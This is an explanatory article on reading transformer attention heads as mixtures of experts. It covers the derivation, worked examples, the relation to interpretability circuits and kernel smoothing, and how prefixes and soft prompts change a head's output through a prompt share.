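# Transformer attention as a mixture of experts, and how prompt tokens influence outputs

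## Attention heads, mixtures of experts and prompts

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer's characteristic operation, attention, updates the model's representation of one word with a weighted average of information from other words. A mixture of experts, an older idea in machine learning, combines several functions that each produce an answer to the same input. Another function, the gate, sets how much each answer counts in the sum. A prompt is whatever someone places alongside the input to steer the model, from a written instruction to a block of trained numbers. Work from 2024 connects the three by rewriting attention as a mixture of experts and treating the prompt as a set of extra experts.

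### The parts of a transformer

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, using embeddings of 512 numbers. This transformer added a positional encoding to each embedding, a second vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence, because the attention formula alone takes no account of order.

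Write $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for the vectors at the $N$ positions as they enter an attention layer. An attention head has three matrices of learned weights, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and computes three shorter vectors at each position: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, is the score:

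$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The softmax function turns the scores at position $i$ into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The head then averages the values with those weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{N} \exp(s_{i\ell})}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The vector $h_i$ is the head output at position $i$. Queries and keys determine how much each token contributes to it, and values determine the content of that contribution.

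Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ affects how sharply a head concentrates its weight. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With keys of length 64, as in the original model, the undivided scores would have a standard deviation of 8, and the softmax would often put nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this hurts training because the gradients become extremely small.

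A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own three matrices. The original model had eight heads per layer, each with an output of 64 numbers. The layer joins the eight outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix, the output projection $W_O$. Each head takes only one weighted average at each position, so having eight heads lets the layer weight the same tokens in eight different ways. Here, "head output" means the vector from one head before this projection.

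The model adds the layer's result to $x_i$. The running sum at each position, from the first layer to the last, is called the residual stream. After attention comes a feed-forward layer, which in the original design consists of two linear maps with a function between them that sets negative numbers to zero. It processes each position separately, and the model adds its result to the residual stream too. Attention is therefore the only part of this design that moves information between positions, so a prompt can affect the processing of the tokens around it only through attention. After the last layer, a linear map and a softmax give a probability for every possible next token.

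Models that generate text must predict each token from earlier tokens alone. The causal mask enforces this by setting $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ when position $j$ comes after position $i$. Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, later tokens get no weight. Transformers that classify images or encode a whole sentence at once usually have no such mask.

Many current models depart from this design. In DeepSeek's V4 models (DeepSeek, 2026), most attention layers compress the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into single entries, and some of these layers then select only the highest-ranked entries for each query. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 attention layers, 69 of which use a form of linear attention without the softmax. The mixture-of-experts interpretation applies to softmax attention as defined above, and only partly to these variants.

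### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts computes

$$y = \sum_{j} G_j(x)\, f_j(x), \qquad G_j(x) = \frac{\exp(s_j(x))}{\sum_{\ell} \exp(s_\ell(x))}$$

The functions $f_j$ are the experts, $s_j(x)$ is the score of expert $j$ on the input $x$, and $G_j(x)$ is its gate weight. The mixture formula resembles the formula for a head output, and some algebra makes the correspondence exact.

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) addresses a problem with training a single network on several subtasks: the network learns slowly because what it learns for one subtask interferes with another. Separate networks avoid this interference if each takes on a separate subtask. Whether they do depends on how the error is measured.

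Suppose the right answer is 10 and two experts with equal gate weights answer 6 and 14. Their blend is 10, so an error function that measures only the blend, $\lVert d - \sum_j G_j f_j \rVert^2$ with $d$ the desired output, is zero, and training changes neither expert. Jacobs and colleagues observed that under this error each expert learns to cancel the error left by the others, so many experts are used for every case. They proposed measuring each expert against the target separately, as $\sum_j G_j \lVert d - f_j \rVert^2$, which gives an error of 16 in the example. Each expert now has to produce the whole answer alone, and the gate shifts weight towards any expert with a lower error than the weighted average. The experts compete, and the system tends to give each case to one of them.

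They tested the idea on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers, using a variant of the second error that trained better. The vowels form two overlapping pairs, and different experts learned to focus on different pairs. A mixture of four very simple experts needed 1,124 passes through the data on average, compared with 2,209 for an ordinary network with roughly as many parameters. Both got 90% of the test cases right, so specialisation sped up training on this small problem without improving accuracy. In every run, all but two or three of the experts ended with a gate weight of practically zero.

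Jordan and Jacobs (1994), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, arranged gates in a tree and trained the model with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which expert produced each data point and refitting the experts. Their gate is a softmax over scores that are linear in the input, $s_j(x) = v_j \cdot x$, where $v_j$ is a learned weight vector. For ordinary regression their experts are linear too, but the output is still nonlinear because the weights change with the input. With two experts, the weight on the first is a smooth step across a boundary whose orientation is set by $v_1 - v_2$. A large difference makes the step sharp, so each expert handles one side of the boundary. Jordan and Jacobs noted that when the difference is zero, the output is a fixed average of the two experts everywhere.

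In these early systems the mixture was the whole model. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made it one layer inside a language model, with up to thousands of small feed-forward networks as experts. To reduce computation, they used top-k gating, which adds random noise to the gate's scores, keeps the $k$ highest and sets the rest to $-\infty$ before the softmax, the same method the causal mask uses. The other experts get a weight of exactly zero, so the computer can skip them. In one comparison, their largest model had 4,096 experts, with four active per token, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, lower being better) was 24% below that of models using about the same amount of computation.

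Dense gating gives every expert some weight, as in the work of the 1990s. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) defines it as top-k gating with $k$ equal to the number of experts. Softmax attention is dense because every token that the mask leaves visible has a positive weight. In a dense mixture, different expert answers can produce the same output. In the earlier example, answers of 9 and 11 would give the same blend as 6 and 14. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* separates predicting well from recovering the individual experts because changes in the experts' functions and in their weights can partly cancel.

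In mixture-of-experts transformers, the sparse layer replaces the feed-forward layer, and the number of experts has grown. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 experts for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2, and describes a move towards many small experts. In each sparse layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, every token goes through one shared expert and 6 of 384 others chosen by the gate, so the model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token. Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts.

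### What makes experts specialise

These layers return to the blend that Jacobs and colleagues warned about. Training adjusts the gate and experts together to reduce the error of the model's final prediction, with no separate target for each expert. Specialisation instead comes partly from feedback, as an expert with slightly higher scores receives more tokens, improves faster on them and so gains still higher scores. Without a correction, Shazeer and colleagues saw the gate settle on the same few experts for everything, so they added a penalty that grows when the experts' total gate weights over a batch of examples become unequal. With the penalty, the experts diverged by themselves, in what they called a virtuous cycle. DeepSeek balances the load mainly by adjusting a bias during training, and in the first three mixture layers of its V4 models, a fixed hash of the token's identity picks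 the experts.

Researchers disagree about what the experts specialise in. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested whether each expert handles a single subject, such as medicine or mathematics, in two open models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. They decomposed the models' internal activity into a large set of fine-grained features, picked for each expert the 20 features that best predict when the gate selects it, and sorted descriptions of all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert had a single subject, its 20 features would fall into one cluster. On average they fell into about 11 in both models, while random assignment would give about 17. An expert's features are thus somewhat more alike than randomly assigned ones would be, but far from confined to one subject. Lasy and colleagues argue that load balancing may be one cause, because when a small batch contains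 text on only a few subjects, a penalty for uneven use forces the gate to spread each subject over many experts.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports clearer specialisation, with experts that perform narrow operations such as completing word endings, stabilising syntax, recalling facts from a domain or enforcing formatting. The two findings may be compatible. An expert that completes word endings would handle tokens from texts on every subject, so it would look scattered if its tokens were sorted by subject. Specialisation also depends on architecture and training. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared gate weights on Hebrew and English text and found a measurable preference for one language in 56.2% of the experts of a Qwen model, against roughly a quarter in a Nemotron model. So even where a layer contains experts by design, the formula does not determine whether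 they have specialised or in what, and this has to be measured for each model.

### Three kinds of prompt

A text prompt may contain an instruction, a few worked examples and a question. The model embeds the prompt's tokens like any others, and each has a query, a key and a value in every layer. Content tokens are the tokens of the input being processed, as opposed to those of the prompt.

The other two kinds are trained vectors used to adapt a frozen model, whose own weights do not change. *Revisiting Prefix-Tuning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes both in the same notation. A soft prompt, which Lester and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a set of trained vectors $P$ placed in front of the input embeddings. These vectors need not match any token in the vocabulary. The same vectors enter the queries, keys and values, so the output grows by one position for each prompt vector.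 Only the first layer receives the trained vectors directly. In later layers, the prompt positions hold what the frozen model has computed from them.

A prefix, which Li and Liang introduced in the same year, enters inside the attention layers. Each layer has its own trained vectors $P_K$, which join the keys, and $P_V$, which join the values:

$$\text{Attention}\left(X W_Q^\top,\; \begin{bmatrix} P_K \\ X \end{bmatrix} W_K^\top,\; \begin{bmatrix} P_V \\ X \end{bmatrix} W_V^\top\right)$$

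Here the rows of $X$ are the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$. A prefix has no queries, so the layer computes no head output at the prefix positions, and the sequence length doesn't change. Unlike a soft prompt, a prefix has keys and values that come from separate vectors, so training can change how much attention a prefix position receives without changing what it contributes.

| Kind of prompt | Consists of | In the queries | In the keys | In the values | Output length |
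|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | Tokens from the vocabulary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Grows |
| Soft prompt | Trained vectors at the input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Grows |
| Prefix | Trained vectors in each attention layer | No | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |

In a model with a causal mask, text prompts, soft prompts and prefixes are more alike than they appear in the table. A text prompt or soft prompt at the start of the sequence cannot attend to later tokens, so its keys and values in every layer are the same whatever content follows. For the content tokens, such a prompt acts as a fixed set of extra keys and values, just as a prefix does. DeepSeek's system stores the compressed keys and values of openings that many requests share on disk, and reads them back to avoid recomputing them. An instruction placed after the content is different because its keys and values depend on that content.

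### The question

All three kinds of prompt add keys for a head to score and values for it to average. In *Mixture of Experts Meets Prompt-Based Continual Learning* (May 2024), Le and colleagues used this to reinterpret prompts in image transformers that have to learn a sequence of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. In their account, each head is already a mixture of experts, and a prefix adds new experts to it. Going beyond the algebra, they also described the pre-trained experts as a knowledge base, to which the new experts add knowledge of the current task.

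The mixture form of attention determines how prompt and content share the weight in one head at one position. Claims about knowledge and tasks also assume that trained models give prompts substantial weight, that the added experts hold something specific to the task, and that their effect survives dozens of further layers. The vowel experts of 1991 were called experts because they divided up a problem, under an error function designed to make them compete. An attention head is trained on the blended output, and whether its "experts" resemble the earlier ones in anything beyond the formula is an empirical question.

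## Rewriting one attention head as a mixture of experts

The formula for a head output differs from the formula for a mixture of experts only in that the head averages values that come from $N$ different vectors, whereas the experts all take the same input $x$. In *Mixture of Experts Meets Prompt-Based Continual Learning*, Le and colleagues removed this difference by treating the whole sequence as a single input, from which each expert selects one token.

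### The derivation

Stack the $N$ vectors that enter the attention layer, each of length $d$, into one column $X$ of length $Nd$. (In the formula for prefixes above, the same vectors were the rows of a matrix.) Then define a selection matrix $E_j$ with $d$ rows and $Nd$ columns, which has the identity matrix in its $j$-th block and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying $X$ by it recovers the vector of one token, $E_j X = x_j$. With three tokens of two numbers each, for example, the matrix that picks out the second token is

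$$E_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The value of token $j$ and its score at position $i$ are now both functions of $X$:

$$f_j(X) = W_V E_j X = W_V x_j, \qquad s_{ij}(X) = \frac{X^\top E_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K E_j X}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Substituting them into the definition of the head output gives

$$h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\exp(s_{ij}(X))}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{N} \exp(s_{i\ell}(X))}\, f_j(X)$$

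This is the formula for a mixture of experts with $X$ as the input, $f_j$ as the experts and a softmax over $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{iN}$ as the gate. The identity is exact and holds for any weights, trained or randomly initialised.

Le and colleagues multiply row vectors, so their matrices are transposed, giving $W_V^\top x_j$ and $x_i^\top W_Q W_K^\top x_j$. They divide by $\sqrt{d_v}$, where $d_v$ is the length of a value. This equals $\sqrt{d_k}$ in the image transformers they study, where keys and values both have length $d/m$ in a layer with $m$ heads. Akbarian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove the same identity with $\sqrt{d_k}$ in *Quadratic Gating Mixture of Experts*. Two of them also worked on Le and colleagues' paper.

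The experts are linear because $f_j$ only multiplies $X$ by a fixed matrix, $W_V E_j$. The score is quadratic because $X$ appears in it twice. Akbarian and colleagues write the score as $X^\top B_{ij} X$, where $B_{ij}$ is a large matrix whose only non-zero block pairs token $i$ with token $j$. If every number in $X$ doubles, the experts' outputs double and the scores quadruple. The head's only nonlinearity is therefore in its gate, as in Jordan and Jacobs's mixtures of linear experts.

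A head resembles Jordan and Jacobs's model more closely if only $x_i$ varies and the other tokens stay the same. The score for every other token $j$ is then $u_j \cdot x_i$, with $u_j = W_Q^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, which has the same form as their linear gate. Their gate uses the same weight vectors for every input, but a head's weight vectors are computed from the other tokens' keys, so they change with every text.

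The index $i$ appears in the score but not in the expert, so a head has $N$ gates, one for each position, that all weight the same $N$ experts. Two positions can weight token $j$'s vector differently, but the vector itself is the same. The slides for *Mixture of Experts Meets Prompt-Based Continual Learning* call this a multi-gate mixture of experts. For a text of 1,000 tokens without a mask, there are 1,000 experts and a million scores. The experts and scores are all computed with three matrices, which in the original transformer have 32,768 weights each.

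### An example at one position

Suppose that a head assigns scores of 2, 1 and 0 to three tokens whose values are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$.

| Token expert | Score | Exponential | Gate weight | Expert's output | Weighted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (1, 0) | (0.665, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.245) |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, 1) | (0.090, 0.090) |
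| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | (0.755, 0.335) |

The head output at this position is $(0.755, 0.335)$. At another position, the query is different, so the scores might be 0, 2 and 1. The experts' outputs stay as in the table, but the weights become 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, and the head output becomes $(0.335, 0.910)$.

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and scores from different query positions can't be meaningfully compared. This is one reason the parameters of a gate are not unique. To remove this ambiguity in their theory, Akbarian and colleagues set the gate parameters of the last expert to zero.

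The weights are positive and sum to one, so the head output always lies between the values. In the example, it must fall inside the triangle with corners $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, so no scores can produce $(0,0)$ or $(2,0)$.

### Masks, positions and biases

With a causal mask, the sum at position $i$ stops at $j = i$, and *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) writes the head output in this form. Each position has one more expert than the position before it. The first position has only one expert, with a gate weight of 1, so its head output is $W_V x_1$ whatever the queries and keys are. If the position in the example were the second of the three, the mask would remove the third token, the weights would be 0.731 and 0.269, and the output would be $(0.731, 0.269)$.

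How the model represents word order determines whether position affects the experts, the gate or both. With the original transformer's positional encodings, position is part of $x_j$ and enters both the value and the score. Many newer language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position. Let $R_m$ be the rotation for position $m$. Rotating by $R_j$ and undoing $R_i$ leaves a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two positions:

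$$s_{ij} = \frac{(R_i q_i) \cdot (R_j k_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The score is still quadratic in $X$, but its matrix now depends on the distance between the tokens. The values do not rotate, so the experts do not change.

In some heads, the gate weights depend mostly on a token's position and little on its identity. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that small models with a single attention layer tend to have a few heads that strongly prefer certain relative positions. One of these heads attended either to the current token or to the one before it.

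Some models also add learned constants, called biases, to the queries and keys. Multiplying out $(W_Q x_i + b_Q) \cdot (W_K x_j + b_K)$ gives three extra terms. Two are the same for every $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. The third, $b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$, raises or lowers the score of token $j$ by the same amount for every query position $i$. A bias on the values adds the same constant vector to every expert.

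Most transformers normalise each token's residual stream vector before the attention layer, partly by dividing it by a measure of its size. The identity remains exact if $X$ contains the normalised vectors, but the experts are then linear in those vectors, not in the residual stream.

### How a head differs from a mixture-of-experts layer

| | Standard mixture layer | Attention head |
|---|---|---|
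| Input | One token's vector | The whole sequence, of which each expert uses one token |
| Weights of an expert | Its own | $W_V$, the same for all |
| Form of an expert | Nonlinear feed-forward network | Linear map |
| Score | Usually linear in the token's vector | Quadratic in the sequence |
| Number of experts | Set by the designer | The number of visible tokens |
| Experts in use | A few for each token | All |

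The second row has the largest consequences. An expert in a standard layer keeps its own weights from one input to the next, so training can make it good at something. Token experts have no weights of their own. Expert 3 multiplies the third token's vector by $W_V$, and expert 7 multiplies the seventh token's vector by the same $W_V$, so swapping the two vectors swaps the experts' outputs. Apart from $W_V$, which all the experts share, expert 3 in one text has only its position in common with expert 3 in another. It therefore doesn't make sense to ask whether a token expert specialises in medicine, as Lasy and colleagues asked about experts in gpt-oss-20b.

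This weakens the description of the pre-trained experts as a knowledge base. Whatever a head has learned is in its matrices, which all its token experts share. The token experts differ only in the vector $x_j$, which comes from the current input and earlier layers' processing. So if a head's experts carry knowledge, they carry it as the words of a text do, after the model has processed them.

The phrase "one expert per token" can also mislead beyond the first layer. In the first layer, $x_j$ depends only on token $j$ and its position. In later layers, it may also contain information that earlier heads moved from other positions, so the expert at position $j$ can pass on information that originated at position $k$. Elhage and colleagues analysed such chains in models with two attention layers. When the second head uses the first one's output as part of its values, the pair behaves much like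 one additional head, which they call a virtual attention head. The effective weight of token $k$ at position $i$ through such a pair is $\sum_j a^{(2)}_{ij} a^{(1)}_{jk}$, the product of the two heads' gate weights summed over every intermediate position $j$. Token $k$ may therefore have substantial influence even when position $k$ has a small gate weight in one layer.

All the experts are active only if attention is dense, and some designs make it sparse. *Mixture of Sparse Attention*, by Piękos, Csordás and Schmidhuber, describes a method in which each head selects $k$ of the $T$ tokens in a sequence and computes attention only among those. The method is adapted from expert-choice routing, the reverse of top-k gating, in which each expert takes the tokens it scores highest. The paper treats heads as the experts. If tokens are treated as the experts instead, $k$ of them are active in each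 head and the rest have a weight of zero.

### The query-key and value-output circuits

The functions $s_{ij}$ and $f_j$ correspond closely to a division that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks, had already been using. Elhage and colleagues observed that the four matrices of a head only ever act in two pairs. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines the attention weights, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what a head adds to the residual stream when it attends to a token. (Here $W_O$ is the block of the output projection that belongs to the head.) They call the first the query-key circuit and the second the output-value circuit. The head's contribution to the residual stream at position $i$ is

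$$\sum_{j} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The query-key circuit computes the scores $s_{ij}$. The output-value circuit computes $W_O f_j(X)$, the output of a token expert after the output projection. Concatenating the heads and multiplying by the full output projection gives the same result as projecting each head separately and adding the results, so an attention layer is the sum of these expressions over its heads.

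In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, we can write each circuit as a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, or about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. The query-key table shows how strongly each token attends to each other token. The output-value table shows how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. In one such model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads were significantly engaged in copying, meaning that attending to a token made that token, and to a lesser extent similar ones, more probable as the next word. They inferred this from the eigenvalues of the output-value circuit, a summary measure they regard as strong evidence but not proof, and confirmed it by inspecting the weights. So in these small models, most token experts make their own token more probable.

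Elhage and colleagues also describe a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run records all the attention weights, and the second reuses them instead of computing new ones from the queries and keys. In an attention-only model, leaving normalisation aside, the scores for the next token are then a linear function of the input tokens. In mixture-of-experts terms, the recorded weights act as a fixed gate, and the experts it combines are all linear.

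Separating the two circuits causes errors because all the gates share one set of experts. Suppose a head should predict "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". The head can attend to "keep" from either "in" or "at", but "keep" supplies the same vector in both cases. If that vector makes both "mind" and "bay" more probable, the head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

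The circuits are mathematically separate, but a token's key and value both come from $x_j$, so changing $x_j$ usually changes both how much weight the token gets and what it contributes.

### Whether the identity is trivial

One objection to this rewriting is that it works for any softmax average. In fact, it works for any weighted average whose weights $w_j$ are positive and sum to one, because a softmax over the scores $s_j = \log w_j$ returns the original weights, and the averaged quantities can then be called experts. By this standard, an average of thermometer readings weighted by each thermometer's reliability is also a mixture of experts. Since the identity holds for every choice of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, no measurement of a trained model could contradict it, and it gives no information about what training has produced.

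Akbarian and colleagues start from the same observation, that attention and mixtures of experts are both softmax-weighted sums of functions of the input. Their best answer is that a precise version of the link allows work that a loose one does not. Earlier research had combined the two ideas in several ways. SwitchHead routes queries to selected attention heads, for example, and Mixture-of-Head treats each head as an expert that a learned router can choose. Akbarian and colleagues consider these links "intuitive rather than rigorously derived". Writing out $f_j$ and $s_{ij}$ identifies a head as a particular kind of mixture, with linear experts and a quadratic gate. That made it possible to prove how fast one can estimate the experts of such a mixture from data. The proofs identify linear experts as a weakness, so Akbarian and colleagues proposed active-attention, which applies a nonlinear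 function $\varphi$ to the values:

$$h_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, \varphi(W_V x_j)$$

They report that it outperforms standard attention in image classification, language modelling and forecasting.

This is a good defence of the identity as a source of theorems and designs, but a weaker defence of it as an explanation. A nonlinear function can improve a network for many reasons, including simply that the network can then represent more functions. An improvement from active-attention is therefore compatible with the mixture reading but doesn't support it much.

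The objection is also weaker than it may seem, because it applies only to the claim that a head is some mixture of experts, which excludes almost nothing. The claim that the experts are linear, share one matrix and do not depend on the position that receives their output is much more specific and has consequences, including the errors with "keep in bay". A mixture with a separate set of $N$ experts for each of its $N$ gates could avoid those errors. But Elhage and colleagues derived these consequences three years before the paper by Le and colleagues, without calling anything an expert. The structure of the head explains these consequences, and the vocabulary of experts is one way to describe that structure.

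### Other choices of expert

The experts can also be heads or sets of heads instead of tokens. *A Mixture of $h-1$ Heads is Better than $h$ Heads* (2020) uses sets of heads. With eight heads, there are eight experts, each of which leaves out a different head, adds up the other seven and multiplies the result by 8/7. The equal-weighted average of these experts is the ordinary sum of the heads, so standard attention is a mixture with a fixed gate. The paper proposes learning weights that depend on the input instead. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats each head as an expert. The gate is one minus the head's attention weight on an attention sink, which is a token that receives much of the weight but adds little to the output.

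The most elaborate version is that of Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention through the Lens of Hierarchical Mixture of Experts*. They argue that accounts based on a single head miss how the value matrix and the output projection interact. Two linear maps in a row amount to one linear map of low rank, which limits what the heads can express together. Their reading therefore covers the whole layer, and describes one number of its output at a time. In the notation used here, the $r$-th number at position $i$ is

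$$o_{i,r} = \sum_{h} \sum_{k} \omega^{h}_{rk} \sum_{j} a^{h}_{ij}\, v^{h}_{jk}$$

where $h$ runs over the heads, $k$ over the numbers in a value vector and $j$ over the tokens. The coefficient $\omega^{h}_{rk}$ is an entry of the output projection, and $v^{h}_{jk}$ is the $k$-th number in the value of token $j$. This has the shape of the tree-structured mixtures of Jordan and Jacobs, with three levels. In the original transformer, each output number would have 8 × 64 = 512 branches with $N$ experts at the end of each.

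Multi-head attention resembles a hierarchical mixture of experts less closely than a single head resembles an ordinary mixture. In Jordan and Jacobs's hierarchical mixture, the gates depend on the input at every level of the tree. In attention, only the gate at the lowest level does. The weights at the two upper levels are entries of $W_O$, which are the same for every input. These weights can also be negative in a trained model, but Nguyen and colleagues assume in their theorems that they are not.

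A further problem with the middle level is that the model's behaviour does not determine which 64 quantities count as its experts. In the notes *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023) points out that multiplying both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ by the same rotation changes none of the model's predictions, because the rotations cancel in the product. Similarly, replacing $W_V$ with $R W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O R^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $R$, changes the numbers in the value vectors without changing the layer's output. In the simpler reading, too, a token expert's contribution is well defined after the output projection, as $W_O W_V x_j$, but the vector $W_V x_j$ by itself is partly a matter of convention.

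Nguyen and colleagues developed the hierarchy to study gated attention. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* reports a comparison of more than 30 ways of adding gates to attention, in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters and dense models with 1.7 billion. The main finding was that performance consistently improved when each head had its own sigmoid gate, a function with outputs between 0 and 1, applied after the head had averaged its values. Nguyen and colleagues represent such gates by a nonlinear function $\varphi$ and consider two places for it. If $\varphi$ acts on the values, the experts at the lowest level become nonlinear, as in active-attention. If it acts on the weighted average, each branch becomes an expert that is itself a mixture:

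$$o_{i,r} = \sum_{h} \sum_{k} \omega^{h}_{rk}\; \varphi\Big( \sum_{j} a^{h}_{ij}\, v^{h}_{jk} \Big)$$

Placing $\varphi$ after the queries or keys would change only the gate and leave the experts linear. Nguyen and colleagues argue that some placements worked better than others because these differences affect how much data is needed to estimate the experts. Their formula simplifies the mechanism in the tested models, where the sigmoid produces a factor that multiplies the head output. This factor makes the weight on a head's output depend on the input, so the heads of a gated layer are more like experts than those of a standard layer.

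Other accounts also treat each token as a unit but don't call it an expert. Kernel smoothing, a statistical method from 1964, estimates a function at a new point by averaging its known outputs at other points, with more weight on the points most similar to the new one. A kernel $K$ measures the similarity between two points, and the weights are $K(x_j, x_i) / \sum_\ell K(x_\ell, x_i)$. Choosing $K(x_j, x_i) = \exp(s_{ij})$ gives attention, with tokens as the data points and values as the known outputs. Shalizi credits Tsai and colleagues with first publishing this result, in 2019. The match is imperfect because a kernel should be largest when the two points are the same, but with different matrices for queries and keys, a token may give its highest score to a very different token.

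Shalizi also addresses the reaction that attention is "just" kernel smoothing. Able researchers promoted kernel methods in machine learning for years without getting results like those of large language models, so the kernel smoother form is not enough to explain why transformers work so well. The same is true of the mixture-of-experts form, which is also decades old.

In the associative-memory reading, each token stores a value under a key, and a query retrieves the values whose keys match it. Shalizi suggests that the words "key", "value" and "query" come from this comparison. The reading fits best when the scores are far apart. If the scores in the three-token example were 20, 10 and 0, the first token would get a weight of 0.99995 and the head would return almost exactly that token's value, $(1,0)$. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the head returns a blend that matches no stored value.

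A hypernetwork is a network that produces the weights of another network. McCormick (2025) describes a head in similar terms, as a small neural network that the model builds from the tokens as it runs. This network has one hidden neuron per token. The token's key supplies the neuron's input weights, its value supplies the output weights, and the softmax replaces the usual activation function. On this view a token is too small to be an expert, since McCormick compares experts to clusters of related neurons. He asks whether a model could sort its stored keys into clusters so that each query only attends to the clusters that match it best.

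A prompt adds experts, as Le and colleagues describe, only if the experts are tokens; if they are attention heads, the prompt just changes the existing experts' outputs.

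## What an added prompt token does to a head's output

If we treat tokens as the experts, a prefix is the easiest kind of prompt to analyse because it adds keys and values to a head but no queries. The resulting formula also applies to soft prompts and text prompts, with differences that depend on the attention mask and the prompt's position.

### Prefix vectors as experts

Suppose that a prefix has $L$ positions, each with a trained vector $p_j^K$ for the key and another, $p_j^V$, for the value. *Mixture of Experts Meets Prompt-Based Continual Learning* numbers the new experts from $N+1$ to $N+L$, after the token experts. In the notation used here, a prefix expert and its score at position $i$ are

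$$f_{N+j}(X) = W_V\, p_j^V, \qquad s_{i,N+j}(X) = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, p_j^K}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

A prefix expert's formula does not contain the input $X$, so the expert returns the same vector for every text and at every position. Its score contains the input only once, as the query token's vector $x_i$, so the score is linear in $x_i$, whereas the scores of token experts are quadratic in $X$.

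The gate for a prefix expert is closer to that of Jordan and Jacobs than the gate for a token expert is. Its score is $u_j \cdot x_i$, where $u_j = W_Q^\top W_K p_j^K / \sqrt{d_k}$ is the same for every text. Because a prefix expert, unlike a token expert, keeps its own parameters across texts, it makes sense to ask which inputs it receives weight on. It can specialise only in this way, since the vector it contributes never changes.

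Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Visual Prompt Tuning*, consider it a weakness that prompt experts don't depend on the input, because the experts in most mixtures do. With 1,000 tokens and the dimensions of the original transformer, making each prompt expert a full linear function of the sequence would take up to 32.8 million weights per expert and head, compared with 512 for one prompt vector. They instead average the patches of an image with trained weights and pass the result through a small network that produces the prompt vector. Both the expert and its score then vary with the image.

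### The prompt share

Write $Z_i^c$ for the sum of the exponentiated scores of the content tokens at position $i$, and $Z_i^p$ for the same sum over the prompt experts. The head output with the prefix is

$$\tilde h_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij})\, f_j(X) + \sum_{j=1}^{L} \exp(s_{i,N+j})\, f_{N+j}(X)}{Z_i^c + Z_i^p}$$

Multiplying and dividing the content terms by $Z_i^c$, and the prompt terms by $Z_i^p$, gives

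$$\tilde h_i = (1-\lambda_i)\, h_i + \lambda_i\, m_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{Z_i^p}{Z_i^c + Z_i^p}$$

Here $h_i$ is the head output without the prefix, $m_i$ is the average the head would produce from the prefix alone, and $\lambda_i$ is the prompt share. The new output lies a fraction $\lambda_i$ of the way along the straight line from $h_i$ to $m_i$. The weight of every content token is multiplied by $1-\lambda_i$, so the content tokens keep the same weights relative to each other.

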